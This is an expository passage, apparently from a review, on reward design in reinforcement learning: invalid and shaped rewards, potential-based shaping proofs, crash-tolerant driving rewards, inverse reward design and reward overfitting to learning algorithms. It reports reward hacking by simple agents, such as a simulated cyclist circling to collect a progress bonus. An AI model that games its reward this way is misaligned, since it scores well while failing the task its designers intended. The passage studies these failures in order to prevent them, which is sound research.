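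One expert, P23, submitted the reward $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$. At each step, the agent loses 0.05 if it is both hungry and thirsty, earns 0.5 if it is only hungry or only thirsty, and earns 1 if it is neither. Booth and colleagues report that this reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty.

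A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why distance matters. It compares the average reward per step over a long time, and ignores discounting, the starting position and the 200-step limit. It assumes that a drink always leaves the agent not thirsty at the end of the step, and that thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step without a drink.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. An agent that alternates walks $d$ moves to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to drink. It reaches the food before thirst returns with probability $q = 0.9^d$. If thirst returns on the way, the agent can't eat, so it turns round. If the agent does reach the food in time, it eats for ten steps on average. On the 4 × 4 grid, the walk takes 3 moves in the best case and 9 in the worst. Averaging over the moment when thirst returns gives these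 figures for one cycle, from one drink to the next:

| Per cycle | Formula | 3 moves | 9 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food in time | $q = 0.9^d$ | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Steps hungry and thirsty | $11 - 11q$ | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Steps hungry, not thirsty | $10 - 9q$ | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| Steps thirsty, not hungry | $q$ | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Steps neither hungry nor thirsty | $9q$ | 6.56 | 3.49 |
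| Length of the cycle | $21 - 10q$ | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| Reward | $4.45 + 5.55q$ | 8.50 | 6.60 |
| Reward per step, alternating | | **0.62** | **0.39** |
| Reward per step, staying at the water | | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Alternating yields more reward at a distance of 3 moves, but staying at the water yields more at 9, with the switch between 5 and 6 moves. By the task metric, alternating is far better at both distances. Even at 9 moves, it keeps the agent fed on about 23% of steps, while an agent that never leaves the water is never fed. If thirst could return in the same step as a drink, staying would yield about 0.45 per step, which is still more than alternating yields at 9 moves.

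On the same assumptions, cutting the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0.3 would be just enough to make alternating the better policy at a distance of 9 moves. P23 could hardly have seen that from the four numbers. Watching an agent on a map with the food 3 moves away wouldn't have helped either, because even a perfect learner would have behaved correctly there.

### Bonuses that change the best policy

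P23 rewards the agent for not being thirsty, which is useful only as a step towards eating. Shaping of this kind is a common way to end up with an invalid reward. In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal in 1998, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the progress reward without going to the goal.

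Suppose the bonus is 1 for every metre by which the bicycle gets closer to the goal, and there is no penalty for moving away. A circle that brings the bicycle 5 metres closer and then takes it 5 metres back gives a bonus of 5 per lap for as long as the run lasts. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the bonuses stop.

Anyone watching can see this fault. Knox and colleagues worry more about bonuses that make the agent learn faster but lower the best performance it can reach. A designer who sees the faster learning will probably think the bonus is working. They call shaping *unsafe* when nothing guarantees that it won't lower the agent's best possible performance. The word refers to the effect on learning, not physical danger.

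Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping failures to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

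The agent gets a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses that bonus when it leaves. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle gains reward on the half of its circle that brings it closer to the goal and loses the same amount on the other half.

To prove that this never changes the best policy, add up the bonuses over a run of $n$ steps, with the usual discounting:

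$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \cdots + \big(\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \gamma^{n-1}\Phi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

Every term except the first potential and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum therefore collapses like a telescope to

$$\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

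If the run can end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, so the first term is zero when it does. If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero with $\gamma^n$, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, and a policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

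Without the condition on final states, the agent keeps $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ when the run stops, and a car could gain by crashing close to its destination. Bahrpeyma also points out that, with discounting, one lap of the circle can leave the bicycle slightly ahead, which corrects the common simplification that a loop earns no bonus. But the bicycle is only getting early part of the total that every policy gets in the end, so looping forever gives it no advantage.

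*Hungry Thirsty* illustrates the difference between this form and P23's. Let the potential be 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives a bonus of 0.99 when it quenches its thirst, −1 when it becomes thirsty again, and −0.01 for each step it remains not thirsty. The bonus encourages the agent to drink but does not reward it for standing at the water. Adding the bonus to the sparse reward does not change the best policy, whatever the distance.

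*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Later researchers have used such knowledge to widen the set of safe changes. Bahrpeyma describes constructions by Forbes and colleagues that correct a bonus for exploring by subtracting it before the run ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the original theorem by identifying all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

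Wiewiora showed in 2003 that when a Q-learning agent keeps its values in a table, potential-based shaping affects its behaviour in the same way as starting the value estimates at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero. The equivalence holds for the usual ways of choosing actions, but not for every learning method. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice, which Knox and colleagues repeat, to put hints about good behaviour into the initial policy or initial values rather than the reward.

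The theorem compares best policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will find the best policy or improve quickly. A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the theorem still holds when the potential changes during training, provided each bonus uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Many modern agents store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored bonus, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails.

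More fundamentally, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whether or not that policy does the task. No potential will get an agent with P23's reward away from the water on the 9-move map, because staying there is already the best policy. Potential-based shaping can help the agent learn without making the reward worse, but it requires a base reward that is already right, and for many tasks nobody has one.

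### Sanity checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed checks that a designer can apply to a driving reward without training a policy, and tried them on the 19 publications in their review.

The first check is for shaping. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaped rewards, and thought 2 more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the middle of the lane, overtake, steer straight, keep away from other vehicles or avoid changing lane. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lane also discourages a driver from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. One paper, on a racing game, acknowledged that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

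Knox and colleagues argue that a penalty for fuel use differs from a reward for staying in the middle of the lane, because the car's owner cares about fuel. The fuel penalty discourages the sudden acceleration that might avoid a crash, but if the weights are right, the penalty for crashing far outweighs it, and trading one against the other gives the best overall result. Nobody cares about being in the middle of the lane for its own sake, so an agent can collect more of that reward while the drive as a whole gets worse.

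Almost everybody would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, so another check is whether the reward ranks the two runs the same way. Knox and colleagues could estimate both runs' returns for nine of the ten papers they studied most closely. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return.

The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used a reward that specifies the wrong task. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage, for a total of 501. A parked car earns 0. In another paper, a crash lost the car 10 points, but it had already earned several hundred for its speed. Crashing scored about 600 in total, and staying parked scored −50. People who consider one step at a time can easily write such a penalty, because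 −10 looks large beside the reward for a single step.

Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds, and they left out discounting, which they regard as part of the solution rather than the task. Their returns are therefore estimates, but the gaps between the returns are wide enough that modest changes to the assumptions would not reverse the order.

### How much risk a reward accepts

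The other two rewards did rank staying parked above crashing. To examine them, Knox and colleagues asked how safe a car would have to be before the reward favoured driving over leaving it parked. They took a third run, a successful trip, and solved for the probability of success $p$ at which the gamble of driving is worth exactly as much as not driving:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

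$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection, a trip of about 20 metres. It gave 0.8 for a success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash. The reward's *indifference point* is the probability of success, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Here $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.835$, so the reward favours driving if the car crosses successfully more than about five times for each crash.

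To compare this with human driving, they converted it into distance. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\Big) \times \text{trip length in km}$$

For the intersection, this gives 0.11 km. The stricter of the two rewards gave 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with accident statistics for American drivers. As a very low standard, they estimated how far a 16- or 17-year-old over the legal alcohol limit drives per collision, multiplying that age group's collision risk by an estimated 37 to account for alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that, and under the strictest, a crash rate about 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers was still acceptable.

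The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Crashes are probably more frequent per kilometre at intersections than on the road as a whole, and the statistics for human drivers include only collisions known to the police. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for considerable error. The researchers also measured success in other ways, so few of them would have needed to notice what the reward implied.

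One defence of low penalties is that with higher ones an untrained agent may learn to stay still. For the intersection reward to require 2,000 km per collision, roughly the drunk teenager's level, the formula implies about 100,000 successful crossings for each crash, and the penalty would have to rise from 10 to around 180,000. (This is an extrapolation from the numbers of Knox and colleagues, who don't make the calculation.) With a penalty that large, an agent starting from nothing would hardly move.

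Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest raising the penalty to its true value during training, so that the final reward has the same best policies as the true one. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Neither remedy guarantees that training will still succeed once the penalty reaches 180,000, but that failure would be a problem with the learner rather than with the task the reward specifies.

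The review contained no case as blatant as the circling bicycle, and Knox and colleagues think trial and error may be the reason. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward until it stops circling. Trial and error is much less likely to catch a reward that tolerates one crash per kilometre, because a competent car may never behave in a way that reveals the fault.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

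All these checks help a person find a fault before the agent acts on it, but they don't help much with environments the person hasn't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the agent treat the reward formula as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the environments where the designer tried it out.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass, and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava, because the reward doesn't penalise it. But adding a huge penalty for lava wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour in Alice's tests, which contained no lava. A robot that knows this can infer that the reward doesn't show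 what she thinks of lava.

Here the designed reward differs from the objective because of the designer's limited abilities, rather than the agent's, as in Sorg and colleagues' account. The assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that serves the objective well in the training environment.

To put this into a formula, suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features of a run, such as the number of squares of grass crossed. Call the weights of the true reward $w^*$ and those of the written reward $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature totals that the robot can expect if it follows the written reward in the training environment $\tilde M$. Then

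$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at the job. At $\beta = 0$, all rewards are equally likely, and the written one gives no information. As $\beta$ grows, the designer almost always picks a reward that leads to the best behaviour. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability that some candidate $w$ is what the designer meant:

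$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$, a candidate that gives high scores to every kind of behaviour would look like a good explanation of whatever reward the designer wrote.

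Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, a grass reward that leads the robot across 4 squares of grass and a dirt reward that leads it around on 8 squares of dirt. She wrote the dirt reward. One candidate for her true reward gives −1 for each square of grass and −0.1 for each square of dirt, so the grass route is worth −4 and the dirt route −0.8. A second candidate gives −0.5 for every square, so the routes are worth −2 and −4. With $\beta = 1$, she would have written the dirt reward with probability 0.96 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second. If both candidates were equally plausible beforehand, the first now has a probability of 0.89.

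Adding a lava penalty of any size to either candidate changes none of these numbers, because neither route has any lava on it. The robot has learned something about grass from Alice's choice but nothing about lava, so it should still be uncertain about the lava penalty.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Planning for the average of the candidate rewards would throw the uncertainty away, because it amounts to planning with one set of average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and choose the route that does best when the most pessimistic candidate judges each step:

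$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

A few of the sampled reward functions will penalize lava, and that is enough to keep the robot off it. Their scores can only be compared against a common reference point, and in early trials the typical feature totals from training worked best.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a target to reach. The test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often a run touched lava, both for their robot and for one that took the written reward literally.

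In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, but the designer had never needed to choose a sensible weight for it. Another version imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that agreed on every type of ground in training. In the tests, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The robot that used inverse reward design took into account that the training maps gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it went to the place where both detected a target.

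These versions are easier than a realistic case, since a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to build a lava detector. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square, and lava produced a pattern the robot had never seen. The designer either fitted a reward directly to the measurements from 1,000 examples of familiar ground, or first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot still avoided lava when the reward came from the raw measurements. All methods did worse with the classifier. It must give every square one of the three familiar labels, so it may label some lava as target before the robot can be uncertain about it.

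The method assumes that the robot knows the training environment and can work out the best behaviour there under each of many rewards. It also assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features. If the robot saw ground only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no such sum that represents what Alice wants. $\tilde Z(w)$ is too hard to calculate exactly even in these small worlds, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. One approximation treats the designer's reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour.

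Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer about such cases would be essential in the long run.

Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach, and P23's reward fits it well. The reward produces the right behaviour when the food is near, as the sparse reward would. A robot that knew P23 had checked only near placements would keep both rewards as candidates when the food was far away, and could ask which to follow if it couldn't tell.

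The 5 experts whose rewards failed even with adjacent corners are a harder case for the method, which assumes that rewards work roughly well where designers tested them, with errors in no particular direction. The experts mostly made the same error of ignoring how rewards add up. If a reward made drinking forever the best behavior on the training map, the method would infer that its designer probably wants the agent to drink forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work.

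### Stating a goal instead

If people are bad at writing rewards, they might do better at writing goals. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". A program then looks for the shortest plan that makes them true. Goals can't express everything that a reward or a logical specification can, because they cover only the final state, but they seem easier to get right.

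In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with fifteen people who were not AI experts. The participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and charge its battery. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour they had seen. They wrote the goal by ticking facts on a list, and the reward by filling in a table with points for taking a given action while a given fact was true. The researchers checked the rewards by value iteration, as Booth and colleagues had done.

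Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be correct more often. Many participants had listed facts that were true during the video but false by its end. For example, they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down. They were describing the course of events, which fits in a table of points but not in a list of final facts.

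This difference depended on the presentation. With new videos that highlighted facts becoming false, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct, though only five people took part. In another version, with 15 people and only the suitcase task, participants gave points for facts alone, not for actions. In that version, 67% of both the goals and the rewards were correct.

Another 15 participants did the reverse, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Yet people strongly preferred goals. In the main writing task, writing rewards took nearly twice as long as writing goals, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.4 for goals.

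Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts can specify rewards about as well as goals, and suggest that better interfaces might make rewards easier to use. Their results don't conflict with the experts' poor results in Hungry Thirsty, because Rani and colleagues set a lower standard. They counted a reward as correct if it could reproduce one run in one small, predictable world, where the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. Under some of the rewards counted as correct, other behaviour scored just as well. Booth and colleagues required a reward to work for every placement of food and water, with thirst returning at random. P23's reward would pass a test on a single map with the food close by.

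## Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

P23's reward would mislead even a perfect learner on a map with distant food. Other rewards specify the task correctly but produce good policies only with the algorithm and settings their designer used. Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*.

### Two inequalities

Let $D$ be the whole range of learning contexts in which someone might use a reward, and $D_1$ the one or few in which the designer tuned it. A reward $r_1$ is overfitted to $D_1$ if there is some other reward $r_2$ for which

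$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

So $r_1$ trains better policies than $r_2$ where the designer tuned it, and worse ones on average over the whole range.

Booth and colleagues adapted this from supervised learning, where a program fits a model to labelled examples. A model overfits if it beats some alternative on the training examples but loses to it on new ones. In their version, rewards replace models and learning contexts replace examples. The analogy is imperfect. Statisticians usually assume that examples are independent, but as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, a designer who has just tried a reward with one algorithm is more likely to change a setting next than to switch algorithms. Also, people who use supervised learning deploy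 the model, whereas a reward designer deploys the policy trained with the reward. If that policy works, it doesn't matter that the reward would have failed with another algorithm until somebody trains with the reward again.

One pair of rewards from their Hungry Thirsty experiments fits the definition well. The reward $[-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5]$ is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, so it is valid on every map. Its rival, $[-0.1, -0.1, 1.0, 0.05]$, pays most for being fed and thirsty. Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning agents on each reward at two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far an agent moves its estimates after each step). They added up the task metric over the whole of training. These are the midpoints of the ranges they report:

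| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5]$ | 98,100 | 53,800 | 75,900 |
| $[-0.1, -0.1, 1.0, 0.05]$ | 87,400 | 76,700 | 82,000 |

If both learning rates are equally likely, the rescaled task metric is overfitted to the learning rate of 0.05, even though it is perfectly valid. If people used 0.05 more than about 68% of the time, the rescaled metric would have the higher average and would not count as overfitted against this rival. Whether a reward is overfitted therefore depends on someone's choice of which contexts $D$ includes and how often each one comes up.

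### The same rewards with different learners

To find out how common this is, Booth and colleagues ranked their 5,196 rewards in several learning contexts. In each context, they trained ten Q-learning agents per reward for 2,000 runs of 200 steps and scored each reward by the average number of fed steps. They counted fed steps from the start of training, so a high score requires fast learning as well as a good final policy.

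They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based on the same statistic, but applies it to pairs of runs rather than pairs of rewards. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Rewards compared | Contexts | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
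| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

The top three rows may partly reflect invalid rewards, because a different discount factor, unlike a different learning rate, can change which policy is best.

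The reward $[-1, -1, -1, 0.1]$ gave one of the largest differences. With it, 1,000 further agents averaged about 12,600 fed steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8. A likely reason is that the agent has to learn larger negative values at 0.99. Losing 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 at 0.99 and −5 at 0.8. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they take much longer to fall to −100, and until then it keeps preferring whatever it has tried least.

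The other six rows compare algorithms. DDQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning. A2C and PPO train a policy network directly, using a second network that estimates returns, and PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. For this experiment, Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that participants in their expert study had tried and that were valid on the easy maps. With each algorithm, they trained ten agents per reward for 5,000 runs.

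The results for PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, agreed most closely. The same reward performed best with both. It was the plain task metric $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, although nearly all the experts had shaped their rewards. In every other pair of algorithms, a different reward performed best with each.

The reward $[-0.5, -0.5, 10, 10]$ is the task metric rescaled and shifted, so it specifies the same task as the reward that worked best for A2C. Q-learning scored about 300,000 with $[-0.5, -0.5, 10, 10]$, but A2C scored only about 60,000.

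The most striking case is the reward $[-0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]$, which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. A score of 107 over 5,000 runs means the agent almost never ate. This reward is probably invalid as well. By the same rough calculation as for P23's reward, staying at the water yields more reward once the food is 12 or more moves away, and on the 6 × 6 grid it can be 16 moves away. A designer who tuned with DDQN and looked only at the average score could easily have missed both faults.

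### Overfitting or luck

Booth and colleagues then repeated that comparison with 30 new agents per algorithm. DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. The difference was still statistically significant but little more than half its original size. Such shrinkage is expected when researchers pick the most extreme of many noisy results and measure it again.

Noise also affected the search for the best reward. For each discount factor and learning rate, Booth and colleagues retested the winner of the ten-run rankings against the top three rewards from another context, using 1,000 agents for each reward. The winner did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. The other two involved the rescaled task metric, which had won at a discount factor of 0.99. In the retest, it also scored higher than the ten-run winners at 0.8 (107,300 to 87,700) and 0.5 (100,700 to 98,700).

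If ten runs give such unreliable rankings, two batches of ten in the *same* context would also disagree somewhat. All the correlations in the table compare different contexts, so they can't be used to tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Overfitting does occur, since luck can hardly explain the reversal between learning rates with 1,000 agents in each cell. But the near-zero correlations probably make it look more common than it is.

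The result for the human experts is harder to interpret. Of the 30 participants, 22 had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid on the easy maps. Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents with standard settings on every reward these 22 had tried. They counted an expert as having overfitted if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. Participant P20, for example, had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

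P20 clearly made a mistake, but the threshold of 20,000 steps is low, since it amounts to 4 steps per 200-step run over 5,000 runs. A typical expert discarded about three rewards, and with three algorithms that gave about nine chances to exceed the threshold by luck. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged each reward's score over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%).

The test also doesn't check the other half of the definition, that the submitted reward was better with the algorithm and settings the expert had chosen. Someone who picked a poor reward after one lucky training run therefore counts as having overfitted to an algorithm. The 68% figure shows that experts often discarded a reward that would have worked better than their submitted one with some standard algorithm, but it doesn't show why. The reason matters in practice because more runs with the same algorithm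 would correct for luck, while only trying other algorithms would reveal a reward fitted to one of them.

### Are some rewards easier for every learner?

If some rewards were easier to learn from regardless of the algorithm, tuning a reward with one algorithm would also help others learn. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) give some support for this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. They generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and found 5,000 under which the intended policy was best. Q-learning learned that policy at very different speeds depending on the reward. It tended to be faster when the reward still favoured the right policy at a low discount factor, so that the agent didn't have to look far ahead. Whether a reward does this depends on the reward and the environment, not the learning algorithm. Preliminary results with a second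 algorithm were similar.

However, some of their advice depends on the learner. They recommend penalizing every step, citing a 1993 proof that rewarding only the goal can make learning time grow exponentially with the number of states. The proof assumes that value estimates start at zero, the same condition that probably made small penalties useful in Hungry Thirsty. The penalty would lose its advantage if the estimates started far below zero. Booth and colleagues suggest that fast learning may come from the combination of reward and learner, and on this evidence both views are partly right.

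### Robots and language models

*FastTD3* (2025) reports a similar effect in a larger task, training the humanoid robot G1 to walk. FastTD3 is a fast version of TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored past steps. A reward tuned for PPO gave a natural gait with PPO, but with FastTD3 the robot made abrupt arm movements that ruled out using the policy on a real machine. The researchers retuned the reward until FastTD3 produced a stable walk. The new reward had stronger penalties, so PPO trained slowly on it and walked too slowly to be useful. The researchers based these comparisons on the gaits rather than on a measured task metric.

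PPO scored higher than SAC and TD3 in one paper and lower than both in another. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to imitate 13 motions, with one reward and one settings file for all algorithms. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, against 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), TD3 and SAC scored higher than PPO and ran more athletically, while PPO settled on shorter strides. The tasks and settings differed as well as the rewards, so the reversal can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

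Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested more carefully how the best reward weights depend on the algorithm's settings. They trained PPO to land a simulated probe, varying one reward weight and one algorithm setting together over a grid of 100 × 100 values, with ten training runs at each point. The best weight on distance changed a lot with the settings, the best weight on velocity changed less, and the best weight on tilting hardly changed. In some parts of the grid, a small change in the values was enough to turn successful training into failure.

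Language models show the same dependence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that different language models do best with different reward models. It also finds that an accurate reward model can train a worse policy within a fixed budget if it gives nearly the same score to all the policy's current answers. In some cases, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

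### Learned rewards that fail the second time

A reward can even fail with the algorithm that helped to produce it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn a reward from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. One policy, the *sampler*, trains on the reward while the network is still learning it, and supplies the behaviour for the comparisons. The researchers then froze the finished reward and trained a new policy, the *relearner*, on it. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the researchers could measure both policies' true returns.

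On HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, the sampler and the relearner both used SAC. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training made the samplers better and the relearners worse. They suspect that a well-trained sampler supplies mostly good behaviour, so the network learns little about the bad or middling behaviour that is all a new policy produces at first.

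They also tried a gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with hardly any return. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves performed about equally well with one network or five, so their performance could not have shown which rewards were sound.

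The experiments used simple tasks and simulated judges, and the effect of longer sampler training did not appear in the gridworlds. McKinney and colleagues leave open whether averaging networks or training the sampler less would help on harder tasks. They say that a learned reward's failure to train a new policy may not matter to someone who only needs the sampler in the environment where it trained, but they don't think such a method has really learned a reward.

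### What overfitting does to comparisons and later training

If a team tunes a reward with PPO and then uses it to compare PPO with a new algorithm, PPO has an advantage. *FastTD3* suggests that this is usual for humanoid robots, because people have typically tuned existing rewards for PPO. Booth and colleagues point out a similar problem when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was useful. Performance may drop just because the reward was fitted to the complete algorithm.

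An algorithm's settings alone can reverse such comparisons. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes how SimPLe's developers reported that it beat an older algorithm, Rainbow, on a set of Atari games. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found it much stronger. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the amount of tuning can change the ranking of algorithms, and that the most important settings often differ between environments. A reward tuned for one of the algorithms adds another source of bias, which is harder to notice if every algorithm receives the same reward.

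The evidence from tuning a reward also becomes invalid if the team later changes the learner, its settings or the length of training. In the learning-rate example, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the rescaled task metric by 45%. The team can keep using the policy it already has, but it can't assume that the reward will produce another one as good.

### Remedies

Dierkes and colleagues recommend searching for the reward weights and the algorithm's settings together, and scoring each candidate by the task's own objective. They compared this with tuning either part alone on the same computing budget. On a simulated humanoid trained with SAC, the default configuration scored 3,273. Tuning only the settings raised this to 4,881, tuning only the reward weights to 5,284, and tuning both to 6,033. For a robot arm wiping a table, the scores in the same order were 101, 132, 108 and 136,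 so tuning both barely improved on tuning the settings alone. On two easier tasks, the joint search mostly matched the better of the separate searches.

Joint search finds a better combination of reward and learner, but it doesn't make the reward work with other learners. It may fit the reward even more closely to the learner used in the search.

Testing a reward with several learning algorithms directly addresses overfitting to one of them. In their study of practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues compared rewards by training 540 agents on each, one for every combination of three algorithms, six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten random seeds. This is practical in a gridworld, but not for a robot that takes a day to train. All three algorithms were closely related to Q-learning, so the test could have missed a failure with PPO. A team with less computing time could retrain agents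 on only its final few candidate rewards, using a second algorithm. For learned rewards, McKinney and colleagues ask researchers to make training a new policy from scratch a regular part of evaluation.

Booth and colleagues also want researchers to consider how a reward was designed when they compare algorithms. A paper would then have to report which algorithm and settings the researchers used while tuning the reward, and how many rewards they tried. Booth and colleagues' advice to keep the task's reward separate from the shaping would help too, because researchers could give each algorithm its own shaping and judge them all by the same task reward.

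## What a guarantee would require, and where the argument breaks

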